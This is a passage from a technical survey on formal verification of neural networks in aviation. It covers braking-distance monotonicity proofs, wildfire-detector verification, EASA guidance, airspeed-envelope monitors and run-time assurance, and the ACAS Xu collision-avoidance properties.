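A brake's condition is one of a few discrete states. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*, the paper that introduced the Airbus method, combines such inputs with continuous ones. If each of an aircraft's four brakes has three possible states, there are 81 combinations, and 1,215 pairs in which one combination is worse than the other for at least one brake and better for none. A proof needs to cover only the 216 pairs that differ by a single step in a single brake, because any larger deterioration is a chain of such steps.

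The method uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which searches for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities when some of the numbers must be whole. A ReLU is not linear, but a switch a, either 0 or 1, makes it fit. If h is the neuron's input, z its output and M a number larger than |h| can ever be, the inequalities are:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ Ma, z ≤ h + M(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z to equal h, and when a = 0, the first and third force z to be zero. The solver then compares two copies of the network, as in the toy network's monotonicity query, and looks for a case where the network outputs a shorter braking distance for a worse brake.

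A trained network will probably break the monotonicity rule somewhere, so a yes-or-no check would tell an engineer little. Vidot's thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), therefore measures the share of the input space in which the rule fails, called the Non-Monotonic Space Coverage. The algorithm divides the space into parts and uses a solver to check whether the rule fails anywhere in each part and whether it holds anywhere. A part where the rule never fails is safe, and one where it never holds counts entirely as a violation. Any other part is mixed, and the algorithm can divide it further. The parts that fail throughout give a lower bound on the share, and adding the mixed parts gives an upper bound.

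Suppose a network covers landing speeds from 50 to 90 m/s and wrongly shortens the distance for a worn brake between 62 and 71 m/s. The true share is 9/40, or 22.5%. Dividing the speed range more and more finely closes in on it:

| Width of each part | Parts failing throughout | Mixed parts | Bounds on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0 of 4 | 2 | 0% to 50% |
| 5 m/s | 1 of 8 | 2 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
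| 2.5 m/s | 3 of 16 | 2 | 18.75% to 31.25% |

An engineer can stop the calculation as soon as the bounds are close enough for the decision. The calculation also locates the violations, so the onboard software could switch to a cautious fixed distance there.

The share measures the volume of the input space where violations occur, not how likely they are in operation. Violations in 2% of the space could affect a third of all landings if they lie around the usual weight and speed. The share also doesn't reflect the size of a violation, so an estimate that shrinks by 1 m counts the same as one that shrinks by 300 m.

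Even a share of zero would not rule out the main danger, because a network that always reports 200 m too little can still be perfectly monotone, as with the battery gauge. Ducoffe's 2022 slides therefore address a different property, over-estimation, which requires the surrogate's distance to be at least as long as the reference model's. Over-estimation is closer to what a pilot needs here, and monotonicity is a useful additional check because checking it does not require running the reference model.

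Other researchers have studied the same problem with different tools. The tutorial *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses braking distance estimation as its running example for proofs by abstract interpretation. *Formal Monotony Analysis* suggests that aviation authorities may eventually require proofs of partial monotonicity.

### One number in front of the wildfire detector

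The Israeli defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have checked a network with a much larger input. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes an airborne system that looks for new wildfires in infrared images. The paper says in one place that Elbit is considering the system for use on aircraft, and in another that the networks already run in the operational system.

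One network picks out suspicious spots. A second network, with 92,481 parameters, takes two 25 × 25 pixel images of each spot (1,250 numbers in total), an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and outputs a confidence score. The system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Missing a fire is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, and the system has to find fires early, when the signal barely stands out from the background.

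The team wanted to show that a stronger fire never lowers the score. A stronger fire changes several pixels in a coordinated way, which the usual input domain cannot express. As with the weather in the CARLA study, letting each pixel vary independently would allow images that never occur, such as a bright rim around an unchanged centre.

Refaeli and colleagues solved this by adding a layer in front of the network. Let b be a recorded background and t the pattern that a fire of normal strength adds to the current image. The new layer has a single input, the intensity s, and computes

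L(s) = b + s·t

This is an ordinary linear layer, with t as its weights and b as its constants. For three pixels with background (10, 12, 11) and fire pattern (0, 4, 1), an intensity of 1 gives (10, 16, 12) and an intensity of 2 gives (10, 20, 13). The verifier then checks the combined network f(L(s)), which has one input instead of 1,250.

The solver searches for an intensity between 1 and 2 at which the score is lower than at 1. The score at 1 is a fixed number that the team computes beforehand, so the query needs only one copy of the network.

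The team generated 2,011 queries, one for each background in its collection, and ran them with α,β-CROWN. The verifier settled every query in less than five minutes on one processor. It proved 1,134 (56.4%) and found counterexamples for 877 (43.6%).

### What those proofs and counterexamples mean

The property that Refaeli and colleagues checked compares each intensity only with the baseline, whereas full monotonicity compares every pair of intensities. Suppose the score is 0.60 at the baseline intensity of 1, 0.90 at 1.3, 0.65 at 1.6 and 0.95 at the highest intensity. The network passes, even though its score falls by 0.25 as the fire grows from 1.3 to 1.6. The 1,134 proofs therefore do not rule out such drops, and the share of samples with full monotonicity is at most 56.4%. The single-step argument for aircraft brakes cannot extend these proofs to full monotonicity, because comparisons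 with the baseline do not form a chain.

Checking full monotonicity would take two intensities as inputs and two copies of the network on the same background, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express. A compromise needing less computation would repeat the one-input query from baselines of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on. These queries could miss a fall in the score only if the score peaked and fell between two neighbouring baselines.

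A counterexample may also be harmless. If the threshold is 0.5 and doubling the fire's intensity lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.95, the property fails but the alert still goes out. Refaeli and colleagues do not report how large the drops are or how many cross the threshold, so the 43.6% is not a rate of missed fires. Some drops could be rounding errors, because the two sides of the comparison are equal at intensity 1 and leave no margin. A small tolerance, such as 0.01, would remove these cases.

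The reverse error matters more. If a fire scores 0.30 at intensity 1 and 0.35 at intensity 2, the scores satisfy the property but never raise an alert.

Each proof covers one background and one fire pattern, with the intensity at most doubled. A different hillside, or the same hillside with slightly different sensor noise, requires a new proof. The fires are also synthetic, since a simulator adds them to recordings of landscapes without fires. A real fire may change shape as it grows, whereas the query only makes the same pattern brighter. The proofs also do not cover the first network, and a fire that it misses never reaches the second.

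The counterexamples are still useful. The team traces them to particular background textures or fire patterns, adds similar examples to the training data and retrains the network. Tracing them gives developers an explanation they can act on, because it shows the surroundings in which the network responds wrongly to a stronger fire.

### Four numbers instead of one: blur

The other property in the study deals with missed fires more directly. From a long distance, a young fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread depends on the fire's position (x, y) within the central pixel and on a blur parameter σ, which varies between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The property requires the score to stay at or above the alert threshold for every combination of x, y, σ and the intensity I within stated ranges.

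Elbit set the threshold from recordings without fires, so that false alarms stay below a required rate. Its engineers then used random tests to find the weakest fire that the network classifies correctly, and took that fire's intensity as the lower limit for I. The property therefore extends a result from random testing to all positions, blurs and intensities in the ranges.

The sensor manufacturer's blur function contains operations that verifiers cannot handle, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. Its errors on the validation samples were smaller than the sensor's noise, which makes it a reasonable substitute. But it has not been proved equivalent, and a score that barely clears the threshold with the network might fall below it with the true blur function. They plan to verify the blur network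 too.

| | Fire intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56.4%) | 548 (27.3%) |
| Counterexample | 877 (43.6%) | 212 (10.5%) |
| Timeout | 0 | 1,251 (62.2%) |

These 212 counterexamples are more serious than the 877 for intensity, because in each one a fire strong enough by Elbit's own criterion scores below the threshold, so the system would not report it. The random tests used to set the minimum intensity had not ruled out these cases.

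The verifier took an average of 43.5 seconds to find a counterexample and 2 hours and 14 minutes to complete a proof. Many of the 1,251 properties that timed out at the four-hour limit may therefore be true. This is not enough to count them as safe, because a violation in a small part of the ranges is also hard to find.

The paper gives two counts of blur queries. Its description of the experiment mentions a subset of 1,698 backgrounds with one query each, but its results refer to 2,011 queries, and the three outcomes add up to 2,011. The running times also support the larger number, because the reported average of 2,188 seconds over all queries equals the total time of the 760 solved queries divided by 2,011.

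That calculation counts each timeout as zero seconds. If each timeout counts as four hours, the average rises to about 3.1 hours and the total to roughly 6,200 hours on graphics processors. The intensity queries took about 126 hours in total on ordinary processors. Three additional numbers turned a check that a company could repeat after every retraining into one that it could run only occasionally.

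### What EASA asks of applicants

A company seeking approval for a learned component in a European aircraft must convince EASA that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. The usual evidence for software does not show this. Cofer points out that tests reach 100% code coverage too easily for a neural network, and that coverage cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data.

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, a set of objectives for each step from collecting data to installing the finished network. *MLEAP*, a study for the agency by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes it as a W-shaped process. It adds steps for data, training and verification of the trained model to the V-shaped process of conventional development, in which engineers go from requirements down to code and then back up through tests.

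The applicant has to verify that the network is stable, meaning that small changes in input do not cause large changes in output, and robust, meaning that it works in unusual conditions. Galibert and colleagues note that EASA's definition of robustness includes rare cases, outliers, inputs unlike the training data and deliberate attacks, and that other standards define the term differently. EASA's definition is broader than Cofer's, so an applicant should state which definition a proof uses. The applicant also has to recheck the network in its final form, because converting it for the aircraft's computer can change its arithmetic.

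The same guidance treats explainability, meaning what people can learn about how a system reached its result, separately from learning assurance. A proof of monotonicity adds only a little to explainability. A mechanic who knows that higher wear readings never lengthen the estimated life can make sense of a falling estimate, but still does not know which indicator caused the drop.

EASA's guidance sets objectives and largely leaves the methods to the applicant. Cofer describes formal methods as an anticipated way of meeting some of the objectives, and the ForMuLA report deliberately recommends no particular tool. EASA published the first version in December 2021 and Issue 2 in March 2024, both as non-binding concept papers. Issue 2 covers systems that assist a person and systems that make decisions under human oversight. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation, NPA 2025-07, on detailed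 specifications for trustworthy AI, a first step towards turning the guidance into regulation.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a matching industry standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In May 2023 Cofer, who still called the draft AS6983, outlined four stages: training on data that represent the operating envelope, verification of the trained model, implementation by conventional methods, and a check that the implementation preserves the model's properties. Verification covers generalisation (the response to new inputs between the training examples), stability and robustness. Applicants should check this outline against the current text, since the committee has had years to revise it.

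Cofer expected approvals to begin with two groups of networks. The first were those whose failure would have only minor effects, for which ordinary testing plus some information about the data and design might be enough. The second were networks for the most critical functions. Here he considered only those with a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and maximum, and asked for formal proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. A braking-distance estimator could belong to the second group, but the wildfire detector, with 1,250 pixel values, has too many inputs. The blur results show how quickly proofs become computationally demanding even when only four numbers vary.

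## Airspeed limits and the flight envelope

Airspeed is an aircraft's speed relative to the air around it, and physics sets both a minimum and a maximum. Staying within these limits is a closed-loop property, so a verifier needs a model of the aircraft as well as the network's file. The file alone is enough to check a braking-distance network or a wildfire detector.

The lower limit comes from the wing. Its lift is

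L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the airspeed, S the wing's area and C the lift coefficient. C grows with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a slower aircraft has to raise its nose to keep the same lift. Beyond a critical angle the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, C drops and the aircraft stalls. Above the upper limit, air loads can break parts of the structure or start flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow. Together with limits on altitude and on load factor (lift divided by weight, measured in g), the two speeds define the flight envelope.

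A learned pilot affects the speed only indirectly. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe tests from July 2023 in which neural networks flew the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. The networks commanded load factor, roll rate and throttle. The speed then follows from

dv/dt = (T − D)/m − g sin γ

where T is thrust, D drag, m mass, g the acceleration of gravity and γ the climb angle. If thrust balances drag and the aircraft climbs at 10°, it loses 1.7 m/s every second, or 17 m/s in ten seconds, although the throttle has not moved. Wind can change the airspeed without any command at all. When a headwind suddenly drops by 10 m/s, so does the airspeed. No bound on the throttle alone can therefore keep the speed in range.

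### The limit as a formula with a margin

In signal temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually", the limit for an aircraft that must stay between 60 and 120 m/s is

G_[0,T](v ≥ 60 and v ≤ 120)

Time 0 has to be after lift-off and T before touchdown, because an aircraft standing on the runway is below the 60 m/s minimum airspeed.

The formula is either true or false of a flight. Engineers also want to know how close the flight came to a violation, and the logic has a second, numerical reading that provides this margin (researchers usually call it robustness):

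- The margin of v ≤ 120 at time t is 120 − v(t), and that of v ≥ 60 is v(t) − 60.
- The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins.
- The margin of G is the smallest margin in the time window, and that of F is the largest.

Suppose an aircraft flies at 80, 95, 112 and then 101 m/s. The margins at these speeds are 20, 25, 8 and 19 m/s, so the margin of the whole flight is the smallest of these, 8 m/s. The flight satisfies the formula because its margin is positive; a negative margin would mean a violation. Any other flight whose speed always differs from this one's by less than 8 m/s is also safe, so a sensor error smaller than 8 m/s cannot have hidden a violation.

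The margin also helps testers find counterexamples. If one simulated gust leaves a margin of 8 m/s and another leaves 3 m/s, a search program can try more gusts like the second. If the check returned only "true" for both, the program would have no basis for choosing between them.

Margins in different units cannot be compared directly. If a formula also requires the aircraft to stay above 1,000 feet, the smaller of an 8 m/s margin and a 200-foot margin has no physical meaning. The engineer first has to scale both, for instance by the width of each permitted range.

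Some limits tolerate a short violation. The formula G_[0,T] F_[0,5](v ≤ 120) requires that, from every moment up to time T, the speed be at or below 120 m/s at some point in the next five seconds. A flight that reaches 123 m/s and drops back to 116 m/s two seconds later has a margin of −3 m/s under the strict limit but can satisfy this formula. Structural engineers should decide whether to allow this, because flutter can destroy a part within seconds.

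Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) note in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that signal temporal logic was originally a language for monitoring signals, not for proving things about them. The margin computed from a recorded flight applies only to that flight. Keeping the next flight safe requires predicting where the aircraft is going.

### States from which the aircraft can still recover

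A controller that acts only when the speed reaches the 120 m/s limit will act too late. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 115 m/s and gaining 5 m/s every second when the controller cuts the thrust, and the acceleration then falls evenly to zero over 3 seconds. The acceleration averages 2.5 m/s² during this time, so the aircraft gains another 7.5 m/s and peaks at 122.5 m/s. It exceeds the limit by 2.5 m/s even though the recovery began 5 m/s below it.

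The states that are still safe follow from the same calculation. Let a be the current acceleration and j the rate at which the controller can reduce it, here 5/3 m/s³. The recovery takes a/j seconds at an average acceleration of a/2, so the speed rises by a²/(2j). While the aircraft is gaining speed, it can recover if

v + a²/(2j) ≤ v_max

and while it is losing speed, if

v − a²/(2j) ≥ v_min

During a recovery from too much speed, v rises as fast as a²/(2j) falls, so their sum stays constant. An aircraft that starts inside this smaller set therefore stays inside it until its acceleration reaches zero, and can then hold its speed. Engineers call such a set control invariant, meaning some controller can keep the aircraft in it forever.

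Delays shrink the set further. The last column of the table assumes the aircraft keeps accelerating at the same rate for half a second before the recovery takes effect.

| Acceleration | Room needed below the maximum | With a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.3 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.2 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 2.7 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s | 10.0 m/s |

At the lower limit, j is usually smaller, because a jet engine takes longer to build up thrust than to lose it. If j is 1 m/s³, an aircraft decelerating at 5 m/s² needs a margin of 12.5 m/s above the minimum airspeed.

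Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that an aircraft flying in formation can be at the minimum safe distance from its leader and still be closing too fast to avoid a collision.

Nobody can write the set of recoverable states for a real aircraft as a short formula, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) define it by prediction in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They choose a backup manoeuvre and calculate where it would take the aircraft from its present state over the next T seconds. The state is recoverable if the predicted flight never violates a limit and ends in a condition that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely. The smallest margin along the predicted flight measures how recoverable the state is. For the aircraft flying at 115 m/s in the example above, that margin is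 −2.5 m/s.

The result depends on the manoeuvre. If the aircraft had airbrakes that could bring the acceleration to zero in one second, it would gain only 2.5 m/s from the same state and have 2.5 m/s to spare. A state that fails the check may therefore still be recoverable by a better manoeuvre, so this method can intervene earlier than necessary, though not too late if the model is accurate.

### Computing every state the aircraft can reach

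An engineer can use reachability analysis to try to prove before the flight that the network keeps the aircraft within its limits. The analysis starts from a set of possible states instead of a single one. A program bounds the commands the network could give in this set, calculates all the states the aircraft could reach by the next control step, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets crosses a limit, the aircraft stays within its limits in every modelled flight that begins in the starting set, up to the last step calculated.

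The sets must contain every reachable state, so the program rounds them outwards, and the excess can build up. Suppose a controller aims for 100 m/s by commanding an acceleration of 0.5 × (100 − v) and holds each command for one second. The aircraft starts somewhere between 96 and 100 m/s. The simplest method bounds speed and acceleration separately:

| Time | Speeds the aircraft can reach | Calculated bounds |
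|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 96 to 100 m/s | 96 to 100 m/s |
| 1 s | 98 to 100 m/s | 96 to 102 m/s |
| 2 s | 99 to 100 m/s | 95 to 104 m/s |
| 3 s | 99.5 to 100 m/s | 93 to 106.5 m/s |

The aircraft's speed settles towards 100 m/s, but the computed bounds on it grow because the method combines the highest speed with the strongest acceleration, which the controller commands only at the lowest speed. With a limit of 103 m/s, the proof would fail after two seconds even though the aircraft never exceeds 100 m/s. Better tools track how the command depends on speed, as linear bounds track dependencies inside a network.

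Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compared five such tools on twelve benchmark systems. One of the tools, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs to look for a violation, confirms any violation with a rigorous calculation, and attempts a proof if it finds none. It settled 21 of its 23 tasks, one of them only after its developers had shrunk the set of starting states. These five results show the range:

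| System and property | Time covered | CORA's result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 5 s | proved | 3.1 s |
| Airplane: limit sideways position and three attitude angles | 2 s | counterexample | 2.7 s |
| Spacecraft docking: keep below a speed limit | 40 s | undecided | 100 s |
| Robot with ordinary training: avoid an obstacle, reach a goal | 6 s | proved | 423 s |
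| Same robot task, network trained on whole sets of states | 6 s | proved | 2.0 s |

None of the twelve benchmarks limits an aircraft's airspeed. The airplane model includes the aerodynamic forces in the network's commands, so this airplane cannot stall. Its attitude angles must stay between −1 and 1, and some flights start with an angle of exactly 1, where any further tilt violates the limit. The counterexample is therefore weak evidence against the network.

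The docking benchmark comes closest to an airspeed limit. The spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance from its target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but according to the report, its calculated set "explodes over time". The starting states may be part of the difficulty. At the closest starting point, 99 m away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s. The margin is only 7 mm/s, so even a slight overestimate there makes the proof fail.

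Training can greatly reduce the computation needed for a proof, by a factor of about 200 between the two robot controllers. The verdict can also depend on how a tool models time. One of the five tools modeled the network as adjusting its command continuously, while the others held each command until the next sample. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute different results on two benchmarks to this choice.

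The longest window in the competition was 40 seconds, but a flight lasts hours. To cover a whole flight, an engineer would have to show that the aircraft ends each window inside the set of states in which it started, so that the same proof applies again. The engineer would also have to include gusts in the proof and repeat it after each retraining.

### A monitor and a simpler controller

In run-time assurance, a simpler controller overrides the network when the aircraft is about to leave the set of recoverable states, as with the drone's monitor in the first section. Engineers then do not need to prove anything about the network. They need to assure only the monitor, the switch, the backup controller and the aircraft model these rely on.

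The aviation standard for this approach is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes an architecture for using functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the reasoning behind this revision while it was still a draft. The draft's title referred to unmanned aircraft, but the published title covers all aircraft systems.

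Hobbs and colleagues distinguish designs by how they intervene. A filter changes the network's command as little as it can. A switching design flies a prepared manoeuvre and returns control once the danger has passed, whereas a latched design keeps control after that, until the aircraft meets a stated condition. Switching is simpler to check than a filter. A filter disturbs the flight less but must produce a sensible command at every moment.

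Singletary and colleagues flew a form of filter on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test experimental controllers. It blends two commands:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ rises towards 1 as the predicted margin shrinks to zero, at which point the backup has full control. In five flights in September 2024, the filter supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. The flights therefore tested the safeguard against a hostile controller but not against a learned one.

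The jet stayed within its required altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet. Near the floor, however, it bounced as control switched back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The altitude limit allows this, but Sogokon and colleagues list the absence of oscillations as a separate kind of safety requirement.

To keep the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, the filter clipped the command. The measured load factor still exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Clipping is less likely to keep airspeed within its limits, because airspeed depends on the commands much less directly than load factor does.

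The filter did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The filter's model leaves out the equation for airspeed and assumes an angle of attack of zero, so it could not predict a stall. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a neural network flew a detailed model of the same jet under a similar safeguard. The simulation monitored speed and angle of attack, but the safeguard's task was to prevent collisions and keep the jet out of forbidden airspace.

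### Learned pilots on the X-62A and the XQ-58A

Neural networks have also flown the real X-62A, protected by "safety trips" that, according to The Air Current, date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told the publication that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. An aircraft in the recoverable set behaves this way because its speed can keep moving towards the limit for a while after the recovery starts.

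Hobbs and colleagues write that such trips may monitor variables including calibrated airspeed (the instrument reading after correction for known errors), angle of attack, load factor and control surface movement, but they do not give the thresholds. The permitted range lies inside the jet's full flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. They also suggest ending a simulated training flight whenever the network would have caused a trip, so that the network learns to stay away from the limits.

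In December 2022, learned agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. In Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, an official says the trip system let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours. Engineers would have to redo a closed-loop proof after each change.

By 2023 the agents were flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and says that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. He does not say how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent, so we can't tell whether the agents stayed within the limits on their own or the trips kept them there.

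The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes a later test with more than 100 test points, in which a new agent evaded simulated missiles while manoeuvring at the limits of the flight envelope. It doesn't give a count of interventions either.

Bowers and Thomas say more about the weaknesses of the safeguards on the XQ-58A. Its flight computer clipped the network's commands, and it disabled the network if the aircraft exceeded a speed or altitude limit. Before the flights, the test team assumed that the network might do anything at any time and worked through what could go wrong. They found that the clipping did not prevent unsafe combinations of commands. For example, a hard pull with the throttle at idle can slow the aircraft quickly, even if each command is within its own bounds. The clipping also did not depend on earlier commands, so the network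 could have rocked the aircraft in growing swings.

The team could not easily change the trip thresholds, so it could not test the trips without flying the aircraft to the real limits. After a trip, an automatic manoeuvre levelled the aircraft, stabilised it at its current speed and then gave control to a remote pilot. After an overspeed trip, this manoeuvre would hold the excessive speed until the remote pilot reduced it. The threshold therefore has to be well below the speed at which damage begins.

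### A stall above the minimum speed

An aircraft can stall at a speed that satisfies its lower limit. In a turn or a pull-up the wing has to produce n times the aircraft's weight W, where n is the load factor. The wing stalls when this requires more than the largest possible lift coefficient, C_max. Putting L = nW into the lift formula gives the stall speed:

v_stall = √(2nW / (ρSC_max))

It grows with the square root of the load factor. In a level turn at bank angle φ, only the vertical part of the lift supports the weight, so n = 1/cos φ. For an aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight (a knot is about half a metre per second):

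| Bank angle in a level turn | Load factor | Stall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 g | 50 knots |
| 30° | 1.15 g | 54 knots |
| 45° | 1.41 g | 59 knots |
| 60° | 2.00 g | 71 knots |
| 75° | 3.86 g | 98 knots |

Suppose the specification sets a minimum airspeed of 65 knots. An aircraft at 67 knots meets this limit by 2 knots, but it will stall in a level turn at 60° of bank. The minimum prevents stalls in level turns only up to about 54° of bank. Raising it to 71 knots would cover the 60° turn but would rule out a landing approach at 65 knots, which is safe with the wings level.

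A better property lets the floor move with the load factor:

G_[0,T](v ≥ 50√n)

A stall-speed margin that accounts for load factor is −4 knots at 67 knots and 2 g, but it still assumes one particular weight. If the aircraft weighs 20% more, its stall speed in level flight rises to 55 knots, and ice on the wing raises it further. A limit on the angle of attack is more direct, because a clean wing stalls at nearly the same angle whatever the weight or load factor.

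The load factor also matters for recovery. A pilot who eases the pull from 2 g to 1 g lowers the stall speed from 71 to 50 knots within a second or so, much faster than the engine could add 21 knots. But a safeguard for another property can raise the stall speed when it intervenes. In one of Singletary and colleagues' tests, the filter, which did not monitor airspeed, banked the jet to 75° to keep it out of forbidden airspace. Holding altitude at that angle nearly doubles the stall speed.

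### A blocked pitot tube

The monitor has access only to a measurement of the airspeed. A pitot tube points into the airflow and measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The instrument subtracts the pressure of the surrounding air, measured through a separate opening, and converts the difference into a speed. If ice or an insect blocks the tube and traps the air inside, the pressure in the tube stays fixed while the surrounding pressure changes with altitude.

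Even a small change of altitude then changes the airspeed reading greatly. If the tube becomes blocked at an altitude of about 1,100 m while the instrument reads 100 knots, the reading rises to 129 knots after a climb of 100 m and drops to 58 knots after a descent of 100 m, whatever the aircraft's actual speed. The aircraft can therefore slow to a stall in a climb while the measured speed stays well above the lower limit, or exceed its maximum speed in a descent while the reading falls.

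Run-time assurance can make a false airspeed reading more dangerous. If the upper limit is 120 knots, a monitor that receives a reading of 129 will act to slow the aircraft. If the backup controller does this by raising the nose, the aircraft climbs, the reading rises further and the controller raises the nose again, until the aircraft stalls. The software works correctly throughout, but the log shows a violation of the upper limit when the aircraft was in fact too slow.

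The specification therefore needs an assumption about the sensor, for instance that the measured speed is never wrong by more than 5 knots. If the measured speed is then inside both limits by at least 5 knots, the actual speed is also within them. A blocked tube violates the assumption, and the monitor needs independent evidence to detect this, such as a second tube, the angle of attack or a satellite-based speed corrected for wind.

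### Terrain

An aircraft flying level at 80 knots into a hillside satisfies every airspeed limit in this section, because the formula contains v and n but not position. Terrain avoidance and collision avoidance with other aircraft therefore each need a separate property.

The two kinds of limit also interact. Aircraft often recover from low speed by lowering the nose and exchanging height for speed. If thrust only balances drag, going from 55 to 70 knots costs

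(36.0² − 28.3²) / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 25 m

of height, where 36.0 and 28.3 are the two speeds in m/s. At 1,000 m this is a minor loss. On final approach, 20 m above the runway, the same manoeuvre ends in the ground, so the set of recoverable speeds depends on the height, and a monitor that looks only at airspeed will count some states as recoverable when they are not.

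## Proved advisories and unsafe encounters: the ACAS Xu networks

The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), a family of systems that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns. Researchers compressed an early prototype of it into 45 small neural networks, which became one of the most popular test cases for neural network verifiers. Verifiers have proved many properties of these networks, but in simulation, following their advice can lead an aircraft into a near collision that it would otherwise have avoided.

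### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They calculated a score for every advisory in every state on a grid, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the resulting raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and the ACAS Xu table still exceeds 2 GB after thinning by a factor of about 180. Recent flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory.

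The 45 networks need less than 3 MB, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex*. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and takes five inputs, which describe the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder):

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 ft (18.5 km) |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's nose | −π to π, positive to the left |
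| ψ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | −π to π, positive to the left |
| v_own | ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Two further quantities determine which network runs: the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 s). The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC, no turn), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

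Unlike the steering networks, the ACAS Xu networks have a known right answer for many inputs, because the table gives the intended advisory at every grid point. But the networks also produce advisories for states between grid points, and the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier tests could cover only a finite number of those states.

### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network must not output COC:

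1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, |θ| ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960
imply y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

Here y is a score, and the subscripts stand for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

Property 6 says that if the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network outputs COC. It applies to the network for τ = 0 with COC as the previous advisory:

12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000, |θ| ≥ 0.7, −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200
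imply that y_COC is the lowest score

The formula covers far fewer cases than the sentence. It restricts ψ to a range of 0.005 radians, less than a thousandth of all possible headings, so it applies only to intruders flying in almost exactly the opposite direction.

Property 3 has a different weakness, in that it guarantees an alert when an alert can no longer help much. At 1,800 ft and a closing speed of at least 1,940 ft/s, the aircraft meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 ft sideways in that time.

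### What Reluplex proved, and how long it took

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that adjusts a trial solution until it satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets the trial solution temporarily break the rule that the output equals max(0, input). It then repairs the broken ReLUs one at a time. It splits on a ReLU, as branch and bound does, only after repairing that ReLU five times.

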